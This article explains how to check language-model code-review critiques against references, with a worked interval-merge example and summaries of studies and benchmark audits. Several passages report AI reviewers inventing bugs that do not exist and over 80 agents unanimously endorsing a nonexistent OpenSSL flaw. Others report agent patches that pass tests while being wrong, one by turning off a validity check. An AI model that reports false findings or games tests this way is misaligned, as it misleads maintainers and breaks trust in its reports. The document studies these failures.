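# Checking language-model critiques of code against reference solutions

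## Code critiques, references and a worked example

A code critique is a review in which a language model lists what is wrong with a program. The model receives the program, usually with a description of what it should do, and returns comments, for example that a loop stops one step early, a function crashes on an empty list, or a name is confusing. Some of these comments are false, and one way to identify them is to compare the critique with a reference. A reference is information about the program or its task that people already have good reason to believe, such as a correct solution or the change that later fixed a bug.

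The *reviewed code* is the program, or the change to a program, that the critique is about. The *specification* is what the code has to do, as stated in the task, the documentation or a bug report. A *claim* is a single statement in the critique that can be true or false by itself. Each claim is checked separately because critiques often mix true and false claims. For example, one may accurately describe a serious bug and then report another that does not exist, and a single grade for the whole critique would hide both facts.

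### Why a critique needs checking, and who checks it

Reviewers can invent bugs as well as miss them, and the newest evidence of invented bugs comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of Verilog circuit modules. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but one passed its tests in simulation and the other failed them. The models saw one module at a time and had to call it correct or buggy without running anything. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. The models differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 rejecting 1.8% of the correct modules and GPT-4.1 rejecting 58.8%.

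Older models show the same tendency on Python. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the problem descriptions and official solutions for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. All of these solutions pass their tests, but GPT-4o accepted only 42% of them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that the rejection rate depends heavily on how the model is prompted. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a yes or no, and 58.5% when also asked to explain its answer. The second figure is close to the 58% rejected in the experiment by Cihan and colleagues, whose prompt also asked for more than a verdict, telling the model to consider edge cases and suggest corrected code.

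Asking for reasons does not always have this effect. In Jin and Chen's prompts, the verdict came before the explanation. When Mahmud had models write the reason first and trace the logic step by step, the accuracy of three short-answer models rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

A model can correctly call code buggy but cite a bug that doesn't exist. Mahmud audited the 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a module buggy, and found that the explanation identified the real defect in 94% of them. Some of the other explanations cited correct code as the defect. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal language construct and never mentioned the reset.

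Eleven of Mahmud's twelve models missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but this result should not be generalized far, because the modules had at most 134 lines and the answer "buggy" counted as a catch whatever the reason behind it. Reviewers do worse when they have to name a particular bug in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a larger project. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its five top-ranked comments, and the agents they tried on two large proprietary code bases did up to 25.5% worse there. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report a rate of only about a third for their best systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The two rates do not contradict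 each other, because the second comes from older models and a different collection of bugs, but at either rate a review that finds no bugs is poor evidence that the code has none.

People check critiques for different purposes. Researchers who evaluate reviewers, as in the studies above, can pick the reference before any model writes anything. People who train models use automated review as a source of feedback. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is acceptable for a reviewer used this way to be over-sensitive, since it should catch as many mistakes as possible, and that it can use information about the task that a reviewer in daily use lacks.

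Developers who act on the comments need nearly the opposite. Trębacz and colleagues built the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They consider a comment worth showing when the chance that it is correct, times the harm it would prevent, exceeds the effort of having a person verify it plus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. They report that code authors at OpenAI make a change after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure measures how often comments influence code authors more than how often the comments are correct, because an author may accept a harmless but mistaken suggestion or ignore a correct one.

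Checking critiques is hardest for maintainers of public software, who receive them from strangers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which proposes a way to filter AI-generated reports of security flaws, says that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently closed its paid bug-report scheme after such reports pushed the share of confirmed submissions below 5%. It also describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL. Agreement among models evidently cannot replace checking a claim against something outside them.

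### References, verdicts and scores

A *reference implementation* is a program that people accept as a correct solution to the same task as the reviewed code, like the HumanEval solutions above. Anyone who has one can run it alongside the reviewed code on any permitted input. A *test suite* is a fixed set of inputs, each with a condition that the result must meet. Cihan and colleagues used one to label their programs, counting code as correct if it passed all its unit tests. Passing shows that the code meets the conditions for the inputs in the suite, so calling it correct on all other inputs is an extrapolation.

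A *known bug* is a bug that somebody recorded before the model wrote its critique. Yang and colleagues collected some of theirs from review comments in which a developer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it before the change was merged. They found others by starting from later bug fixes and tracing the history of the altered lines back to the pull request that introduced the bug. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* describes a similar set of Linux kernel bugs, drawn from the last 1,000 changes tagged as fixes. Human reviewers had let all of these bugs through. Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the kernel, found 53.6% of them when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

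Many known bugs have a *reference fix*, the code change that removed the bug from the reviewed code. Pereira and colleagues supply one with each of their tasks. A fix shows where the bug was and one way to remove it, but not whether anything else is wrong with the code. A *solution path* records the steps to a correct solution, either as a written explanation of the algorithm or as the sequence of intermediate results. It is the reference to use when the doubtful part of a critique is its reasoning.

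The checker's verdict on a claim is *confirmed* if the reference shows that the claim is true, *refuted* if it shows that the claim is false, and *undecided* if it shows neither. An undecided claim may still be true. For example, a test suite cannot show whether a comment is misspelt, so a checker who marked every claim about spelling as refuted could count correct claims as errors. A claim that reports a problem the code does not have is a *false alarm*.

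Two scores describe a critique as a whole:

- precision = true claims / all claims in the critique
- recall = real bugs that the critique finds / all real bugs in the reviewed code

The numerator of precision counts true claims, while the numerator of recall counts distinct bugs found. Suppose a program has four bugs and a critique makes four claims. Three claims are true, but two of those describe the same bug. Precision is 3/4, but the critique has found only two bugs, so recall is 2/4. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a sizeable program, so researchers compute recall over known bugs. Yang and colleagues measure the share of known bugs that appear among an agent's first *k* comments. They do not measure precision, and a comment that matches no known bug may well describe an unrecorded one.

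Pereira and colleagues report the share of known defects that a system finds and the share of its comments that are useful. The second measure is looser than precision because it counts good stylistic suggestions. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the known defects, while 78.0% of its comments were useful.

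The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead here because papers differ on which answer counts as positive. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive answer, so the same mistake would be a false positive.

### Early critique models

The research behind these reviewers began with summaries of texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques, then showed up to eight of the models' critiques to people looking for flaws in a summary. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were simply accepting false criticisms, the researchers also used summaries in which a writer had deliberately planted and recorded a hard-to-detect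 flaw. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unassisted readers. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid and 73% of the others, so the extra finds did not bring many more false ones.

The planted flaw was in effect a known bug. Saunders and colleagues also had tasks where a program could check critiques, such as adding two six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order. For example, a hand-coded routine could check a critique that a certain digit of the sum should be 4. They hoped more generally that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, and gave the example that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. That seems right for claims specific enough to verify, but is much less clear for vague ones.

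In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. They warned that the bugs it invented could mislead the people it was meant to help. Trębacz and colleagues name CriticGPT as an influence on the Codex reviewer, which can also search the whole code base and run code.

### The interval example

One small task can illustrate every kind of check. A function receives a non-empty list of intervals in any order, each written as a start and an end. It must merge the intervals that overlap and return the resulting list sorted by start. For `[[1, 4], [3, 6], [8, 9]]`, the right answer is `[[1, 6], [8, 9]]`. The specification leaves open whether intervals that only touch, such as `[1, 4]` and `[4, 6]`, should merge.

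This is the reviewed code, in Python:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    intervals.sort()
    out = [list(intervals[0])]
    for start, end in intervals[1:]:
        if start <= out[-1][1]:
            out[-1][1] = end
        else:
            out.append([start, end])
    return out
```

And this is the reference implementation:

```python
def merge_reference(intervals):
    ordered = sorted(intervals)
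    out = [list(ordered[0])]
    for start, end in ordered[1:]:
        if start <= out[-1][1]:
            out[-1][1] = max(out[-1][1], end)
        else:
            out.append([start, end])
    return out
```

Both functions sort the intervals, start the output `out` with the first, and go through the rest in order. If an interval starts no later than the last interval in `out` ends, they merge the two. Otherwise, they add it to `out`. Both use `<=` for this comparison, so they merge intervals that touch.

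The reviewed code differs from the reference in two ways. It sorts the input list in place, while the reference sorts a copy. When intervals overlap, it replaces the stored end with the new end, while the reference takes the larger of the two. Both return the right answer for the three intervals above. A solution path for the task might read: "Sort by start, track the largest end so far, and open a new interval whenever the next start is greater than that end."

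Suppose that a model reviews the first function and returns a critique with seven claims:

1. The input `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` yields `[[1, 3]]`.
2. An empty list crashes the function.
3. The function wrongly merges intervals that only touch.
4. It takes quadratic time, so that doubling the number of intervals roughly quadruples the work.
5. It changes the caller's list.
6. It fails on unsorted input.
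7. The variable `out` is badly named.

The seven claims in the list are invented, but they are typical of the complaints models make about code. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations models gave for rejecting correct programs, and their categories include boundary errors, requirements that the task does not contain, performance and readability. In nearly half of the explanations (48.2%), the models alleged faulty logic, often without giving a testable example. Claim 1 includes such an example, with an input and the expected result, but claim 6 has neither. Resembling a common false complaint is not evidence that a claim is false, so each of the seven needs its own check.

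## Sorting the claims by what a reference can settle

Checking a critique starts with splitting it into individual claims and rewriting each one to state what would make it true. Until then, it is often unclear whether a reference is relevant to a claim.

One review comment can contain several claims. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers reply to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. In one comment, CodeRabbit stated that a helper function used two names, that the file imported neither, and that this would cause errors at run time. The developer replied that the function using those names no longer existed. The imports were missing, but the claims about the function and the run-time errors were false.

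Suggestions can also depend on claims. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that advised a Java programmer to call `isPresent()` on a value instead of comparing it with null. This assumes that the value is an `Optional`, Java's wrapper for a value that may be missing. But the code calls `.length()` on the value, and `Optional` has no such method, so the assumption is false and the suggested code would not compile.

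Questions such as "Why do we need this?" are neither true nor false, so a checker can set them aside unless they imply a claim. Such questions are common in human reviews. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCRCEval*, sampled 100 comments from each of two widely used datasets and found that 38% and 46% were questions.

Rewriting matters because a claim can be literally true while its point is false. Claim 6 in the interval example states that the function fails on unsorted input. Some unsorted lists do give a wrong result, such as `[[2, 3], [1, 10]]`, which yields `[[1, 3]]`. But the same intervals in sorted order give the same wrong result, because the function sorts the list before doing anything else. The natural reading of claim 6, that the order of the input causes the failure, is therefore false. It is best to decide how to read a claim before running any code, so that the result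 cannot influence the reading. Splitting claims also changes their number, and therefore precision, so anyone comparing several critiques should split them all by the same rules.

### Wrong results and correct code

Many claims are that the code gives a wrong result on some input. A checker can confirm such a claim by finding a *witness input*, a permitted input on which the reviewed code gives a wrong result. A reference implementation supplies the right result for comparison. If several results are acceptable, the checker instead needs an *output checker*, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable. Claim 1 specifies an input, so running both functions on it once is enough to decide the claim. If the reviewed code had returned the right result, claim 1 would be false, but the function could still have a bug elsewhere.

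The opposite claim is that the code is correct on all permitted inputs. Critiques make it when they approve a program, or when they state that a function handles duplicates correctly. Let *P* be the set of permitted inputs and *f(x)* the result of the reviewed code on input *x*, and let *S(x, y)* mean that *y* is an acceptable result for *x*. Then:

- the code has a bug if *S(x, f(x))* is false for at least one *x* in *P*
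- the code is correct if *S(x, f(x))* is true for every *x* in *P*

A single witness input proves that the code has a bug, but a thousand runs without one do not prove that the code is correct, because *P* usually contains untested inputs. Testing can prove correctness when *P* is small enough to test completely, such as the 256 possible values of one byte.

Agreement on many inputs is still evidence. Suppose the reviewed code agrees with the reference on 1,000 inputs drawn at random. If the two disagreed on more than 0.3% of inputs drawn this way, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be below 5%. But this applies only to inputs drawn the same way. The reviewed merge function can go wrong only when an interval ends before an earlier one that it overlaps. This never happens if all the test intervals have the same length, so any number of such tests will show agreement.

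We can't close this gap with a program that always decides correctly whether two programs are equivalent, because no such program can exist. To see why, take any program *Q*, and write one function that runs *Q* and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. The two functions are equivalent exactly when *Q* eventually stops. Such a program could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. People can still prove particular programs equivalent or particular claims false, as the sorting line does for claim 6.

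Vague bug reports are therefore hard to refute. If a critique warns that the code "may fail on some edge cases", an unsuccessful search for a failing input leaves the claim undecided, so it is worth asking the reviewer to supply one.

Even a correct input may not reproduce a bug every time. One of the test programs used by Lu and colleagues has two methods that acquire the same two locks in opposite orders. If two threads call these methods at the same time, each can wait forever for the other. Most runs may finish normally, so the order of the locks in the code is better evidence of whether the program can deadlock than a successful run.

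### Causes, fixes and effects beyond the return value

Some claims also state what causes a bug or where it is. A reviewer might say that the merge function fails because it replaces the stored end of an interval with the new one. A reference fix confirms this if it changes only that line and the witness input then gives the right result. The solution path also supports the claim, because the code does not follow its instruction to track the largest end so far. A reference fix in a different place does not refute the claim, since programmers can often fix the same bug in several places. A witness input that still fails after someone corrects the blamed line is better evidence against it.

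A checker can test a proposed fix by applying it and running the changed code. If the code gives a wrong result on even one permitted input, including one the original code handled properly, the fix is incorrect. Passing tests support the fix, but with the same limits as before. The reference fix is a useful comparison, although a correct fix can look quite different from it.

Claims about speed and memory need different evidence depending on whether they concern growth or a limit. "It takes quadratic time" is a claim about how the work grows, and counting steps settles it. Sorting *n* intervals takes at most about *n* log *n* steps and the loop visits each interval once, so claim 4 is false. Timing the function on increasingly long lists can support this count, but covers only the lengths tried. Whether a million intervals take more than two seconds has to be measured on a stated machine.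 A reference implementation can show that faster code is possible, but not that the reviewed code is too slow. In another example from Lu and colleagues, a model points out that a method looks up the same key twice when it only needs to do so once. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, but a measurement is needed to show whether the saving matters.

A *side effect* is a change that a function makes besides returning a value, for example to its arguments, a file or a database. The checker can test a claimed side effect by comparing the state before and after a call. If the state is unchanged, the claim is false for that call, but showing that the function never changes anything requires reasoning from the code. A reference implementation helps only if the checker compares state as well as returned values, and the checker still needs the specification to decide whether the change is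 allowed.

Security claims allege that an attacker can make the program do something it should not. The strongest confirmation is a demonstration that something the attacker controls can cause the forbidden effect. A record of the same flaw and its later fix also counts as confirmation. A failed attack leaves the claim undecided. To refute the claim, the checker has to show that attackers cannot reach the code or that the dangerous operation does not exist.

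Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe a model that warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The code change only replaced a call that waits for its result with one that does not. It built no query, so it did not introduce the alleged flaw. Older database code elsewhere might still be vulnerable, but the change alone cannot settle that separate claim.

### Requirements, design and style

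Checking a claim about what the code must do requires the specification. A reference implementation is weaker evidence unless the project treats it as the standard, because it may only show what one programmer chose. Often the requirement is not written down. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 470 discussions of AI review comments that developers had not marked as resolved. Developers defended the existing code as a deliberate decision in 112 of them and rejected the comment as incorrect in 67. A checker who has only the code and a reference solution could easily misjudge comments about such deliberate decisions.

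A reference solution is less able to settle claims about design and style. It may use a different name or structure, but that doesn't make its choice better. Some of these claims have a factual part, such as whether a variable is unused or a name breaks the project's written conventions. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can check many such facts.

Whether a design will make code easier to maintain depends on what happens later. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists relevant outcomes, including later bugs, rework and how often people revert changes. It finds much less evidence on these than on whether models complete the immediate task.

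### The seven example claims

The table sorts the seven claims about the merge function.

| Claim | Class | What would make it true | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` yields `[[1, 3]]` | Wrong result on some input | The function returns this, and the right answer is different | One run of each function |
| 2. An empty list crashes it | Wrong result on some input | The call raises an error, and empty lists are permitted | A run, then the specification |
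| 3. It wrongly merges touching intervals | What the specification requires | It merges them, and the specification forbids this | A run, then the specification |
| 4. It takes quadratic time | Speed and memory | The work grows with the square of the list's length | Counting steps, with timings as support |
| 5. It changes the caller's list | Side effects | The list is different after a call | Comparing the list before and after |
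| 6. It fails on unsorted input | Wrong result on some input | The order of the input causes a wrong result | The line that sorts the list |
| 7. `out` is badly named | Design and style | A judgement about readability | No reference |

Claim 2 is literally true, because the function crashes when it tries to read the first interval of an empty list. But the specification guarantees a non-empty list, so the claim is a false alarm as a bug report. The reference implementation also crashes on an empty list. This doesn't make the literal claim false, and the crash would still be a bug if the specification allowed empty lists.

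Claim 3 is undecided because the specification does not cover touching intervals. The reference merges them too, but this shows only that its programmer made the same choice.

Claim 5 is true, but a checker who compares only return values will miss it. Comparing the list before and after the call can also miss it if the test list is already in order, as `[[1, 4], [3, 6], [8, 9]]` is. With `[[3, 6], [1, 4]]`, the change is visible. The specification doesn't forbid changing the list, so whether this is a problem depends on what the caller does with the list afterwards.

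### How review comments divide between function and maintenance

The share of claims that a reference can settle depends on what reviewers write about. Human reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to understand or change. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from industrial reviews and 371 from student reviews, and found that 75% did not affect what the software visibly did. They point out that methods that rely on running the code cannot detect such defects. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014) reports a similar 75:25 ratio of maintainability to functional problems in over 1,400 changes to reviewed code.

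AI reviewers can have nearly the opposite emphasis. Lin and colleagues classified 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, using GPT-5.1 for most of the labels, and put 75.9% of them under functionality and 24.1% under maintenance. They included only comments that developers had answered, about 9% of CodeRabbit's inline comments in the projects studied, so the split among all its comments could differ.

The subject of the comments also varies by product. Cynthia and colleagues looked at comments that developers had marked as resolved. Missing or faulty functionality accounted for about 88% of these for Cursor and Codex but only 18% for GitHub Copilot, whose resolved comments were more often about alternative solutions or documentation.

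A reference implementation cannot always settle a functional comment. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 17.7% of the comments concerned validation, meaning detecting and handling invalid values. Many of these presumably resemble claim 2, where the answer depends on which inputs the specification permits.

Developers rejected functional and maintenance comments about equally often (56.2% and 56.7%), but for different reasons. They dismissed 35.1% of functional comments and 25.1% of maintenance comments as invalid, a category that includes redundant and out-of-scope suggestions. A preference for their own approach or a deliberate compromise was a more common reason for rejecting maintenance comments. About 24% of all answered comments reported a nonexistent problem. The researchers traced 43% of these false alarms to a poor understanding of the system's overall design, so a correct version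 of the reviewed function might not have been enough to expose them.

Ignoring every claim that a reference cannot settle would exclude comments that developers value. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a survey in which practitioners ranked comments on the solution approach among the five most useful types.

### Judging claims without a reference

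Researchers have developed methods for judging critiques when no reference is available. CRScore, presented by Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2025), in *CRScore*, builds a list of points that a good review might address and measures how well the critique matches it. A small language model, which the researchers trained on examples written by GPT-4, describes the code change and its likely consequences. Static analysers add problems such as unused variables. Another model converts each point and each sentence of the review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sentence and a point match if the similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.7314. The method then calculates three scores:

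- conciseness = review sentences that match at least one point / all review sentences
- comprehensiveness = points that match at least one review sentence / all points
- relevance = 2 × conciseness × comprehensiveness / (conciseness + comprehensiveness)

For example, if three of four sentences match and the review covers two of five points, conciseness is 0.75, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and relevance is about 0.52. The first two scores resemble precision and recall, but they measure whether the review is on topic, so a sentence that raises the right issue but gets it wrong can still count as a match.

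The list of points also contains errors. Two of the researchers checked what the model wrote for 300 code changes and found 82.6% of the points correct. In Java, 13.2% were wrong and 7.7% were impossible to verify. Matching is even less reliable. At the chosen threshold, human raters had also made only 52% of the method's matches, and the method found 69% of the raters' matches. It tended to underrate short questions and overrate reviews that contained code.

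CRScore's relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of individual reviews, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-4o, used directly as a judge, reached 0.605. CRScore did much better at ranking nine review systems by average quality, with a correlation of 0.95, so it is better suited to comparing reviewers than to deciding whether to believe a particular claim. The best system in the comparison was GPT-3.5, so the result may not carry over to current models.

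HalluJudge comes closer to checking single claims. It gives a language model the code change and a review comment, and asks it to rate how well the change supports the comment's claims, from 0 (fully aligned) to 4 (completely misaligned). It defines a comment as a hallucination if even one of its claims is unsupported.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested it on 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written about code at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators considered 32 of the comments misaligned. The best version used Gemini 3 with a prompt that made it argue for and against the comment before deciding, and its precision and recall were both 0.85. Asking Gemini 3 directly for a judgement did almost as well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.82, and cost less than one cent per comment on average. GPT-5.1 scored between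 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the prompt. Because the test had only 32 misaligned comments, a few different judgements would change these figures noticeably.

The evidence from daily use is weaker. The researchers also collected 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had reacted to, 66% of them with a thumbs-up. Among the comments that HalluJudge considered grounded, the share with a thumbs-up was hardly higher, at 67% to 72%. Every version would have filtered out at least 35% of the comments that developers liked. A thumbs-up doesn't prove that a comment is true, but these results are a reason not to delete comments based on HalluJudge alone.

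Being grounded in the code change is also different from being true. The judge may count a correct warning about another file as ungrounded because it cannot see that file. A comment may also describe the changed lines accurately but misjudge what is required. In the interval example, a grounding check could reject claim 6 because the code visibly sorts its input. For claim 7, it could confirm that a variable called `out` exists, but not that the name is bad.

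## Choosing a reference and testing it

The class of a claim limits which references could settle it. Among those, the choice usually depends on which ones already exist, because creating a new one can take more work than the review it would check.

| Reference | Claims it suits best | Source and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Wrong results on any permitted input | Free with many published exercises; otherwise, somebody has to write a second program |
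| Test suite | Wrong results on the inputs in the suite | Comes with most maintained projects and costs only the time to run it |
| Known bug | Whether the critique found that bug | A search through the project's history, once somebody has found the bug |
| Reference fix | The cause and location of a bug | The same search, plus the work of isolating the change that removed the bug |
| Solution path | The algorithm and how its work grows | Often published for contest problems, but rare for ordinary code |

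A reference implementation is usually the best choice for checking claims about wrong results because it gives an answer even for inputs that nobody anticipated. It doesn't have to be fast, and a slow, simple program is often easier to write and trust. If the reviewed code is a rewrite, the old version can serve as the reference for whatever the rewrite was supposed to preserve.

Checking that a reference is correct can take more work than obtaining it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to resolve a real issue in an open-source Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500, and that many flawed tasks still got through.

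A faulty reference can make a checker refute a true claim or confirm a false one. If the reference merge function had the same bug as the reviewed code, both would return `[[1, 3]]` for the input in claim 1, and the checker would wrongly refute the claim. If only the reference had the bug, the outputs would differ, and the checker would confirm a bug that the reviewed code doesn't have.

### When the reference is wrong

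Reference programs contain the same kinds of mistakes that reviewers look for in other code. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes an audit of the calculator programs behind a benchmark of medical calculations. The auditors fixed over 20 errors, including nine in formulas or logic and three in thresholds. One program multiplied where it should have divided. Another, which scores the severity of pneumonia, compared a blood value with 19 instead of 20. If the code under review had the same threshold error, a reviewer who reported it would have been right, but a comparison with this reference would have marked the report wrong.

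One omission in a reference program can make many reference answers wrong. Under the instructions for RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations, a certain amount cannot fall below zero, but the reference program omitted this limit. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored it, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. The same audit found two conflicting reference amounts in OpenExempt, a benchmark about how much property a debtor can protect from creditors. An intermediate answer gives a maximum of $4,450, while the final answer allocates $8,200. The conflict alone does not show which amount is wrong.

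Running a reference on its own tests catches some errors. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific programming benchmark, notes that users of the original had reported reference solutions that failed their own tests. But passing is no evidence that the reference is correct if the expected results came from the reference itself.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*) built automatic graders for 23 tasks in which coding agents revive old software or write engineering programs from a specification. In one task, the reference handled a delay in a way that contradicted the specification's worked example. The researchers noticed only when three language models produced identical logs that ran one cycle ahead of the reference's log. They now recommend including a test whose expected results a person has worked out by hand.

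They found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had initially blamed the model. They may have found more defects that rejected correct work partly because people are more likely to inspect an unexpected failure than a pass.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, shows how often tests reject correct work even after careful screening. The audit covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these problems.

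The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was narrow tests. These require implementation details that the description does not specify. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not include this name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. Another 18.8% of the problems had wide tests, which check behaviour that the description does not ask for. For example, one fix to the mathematics library sympy resolved three reported issues and came with tests for all three, but the task description covered only one.

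The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for o3, and bad tests are one reason a problem can be hard. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had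 passed, so both counts could be too low.

The broken tasks have tests that are too lenient or too strict, missing requirements, or misleading descriptions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post based on an independent audit of the whole set, calls 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. The two estimates may differ partly because this range leaves out lenient tests.

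A checker whose test is stricter than the specification will count a reviewer's approval of correct code as a mistake. In the merge task, the specification doesn't say whether each interval should be a tuple or a list, so a correct solution could return `[(1, 6), (8, 9)]` instead of `[[1, 6], [8, 9]]`. Python treats the two as unequal, so a simple comparison with the reference output would wrongly fail the solution.

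Numerical tests can also require more precision than the task allows. Liu and colleagues checked for this by solving every case with the method that the specification prescribes and measuring the error. The method could not meet four of their error limits.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches, or proposed code changes, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The coding agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands wrote the patches. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

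They then searched for differences in behaviour between each patch and the reference fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that lead to the changed code and prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one version and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times per version to remove tests with unstable results. This exposed a difference in 29.6% of the patches.

In one example, sympy had a bug that made it reject ordinary points in a certain mode, with an error saying their coordinates were imaginary. The reference fix corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, while the agent's patch turned the check off in that mode. Both versions accept ordinary points, but the agent's version also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate.

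Most differences were much harder to judge. The researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches and found 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. In two of the correct cases, the difference came from an unrelated change in the reference fix. A difference from a reference fix is therefore a good reason to investigate a patch, but in this sample inspection gave a definite answer for only about a third of the patches.

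Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to separate real errors from harmless differences by starting with the task description. For each patch that passed its benchmark's tests, an AI agent lists the requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch if it meets three conditions:

- it checks something that the task requires
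- the reference solution passes it
- the patch fails it

A second agent reviews the first condition, and it may not infer requirements from the reference.

Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing patches by recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%). The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, although DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid gaps like these.

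One rejected patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to store the locations of album images in the database. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but never created the matching database column. The patch passed because the benchmark's only test for the task checked that the program detected a file called `cover.jpg`.

Yao and colleagues assume that *T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *G*, where *T* is the behaviour the benchmark's tests check, *R* is the behaviour the task requires, and *G* is the behaviour of the reference solution. Under this assumption, undetected errors are in behaviour that belongs to *R* but not *T*, and any behaviour in *G* but not *R* is an implementation choice that the task doesn't require. The narrow and wide tests in OpenAI's audits violate *T* ⊆ *R* because they check behaviour the task doesn't require. A reference that lacks a required behaviour violates *R* ⊆ *G*,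 and TestJack then discards a valid test because the reference fails it.

The results also depend on how well GPT-5.5, which ran the audit, interpreted the task descriptions. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that reuses each test on every patch for the same task. The full audit had rejected only 49.2% of the 1,863 patches that this version rejected on three of the benchmarks. They attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. Almost all the patches in this comparison came from DeepSWE, so the 43.5% for that benchmark is less certain than its precision suggests.

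The full audit of these three benchmarks cost about $26,000 in model use, or roughly $9 per patch. This may be reasonable for a widely used benchmark, but it is a lot for checking a single review comment.

### Choices that the specification leaves open

When a task has several correct answers, an output checker works only if someone can specify which answers are acceptable. Some benchmark builders exclude such tasks.

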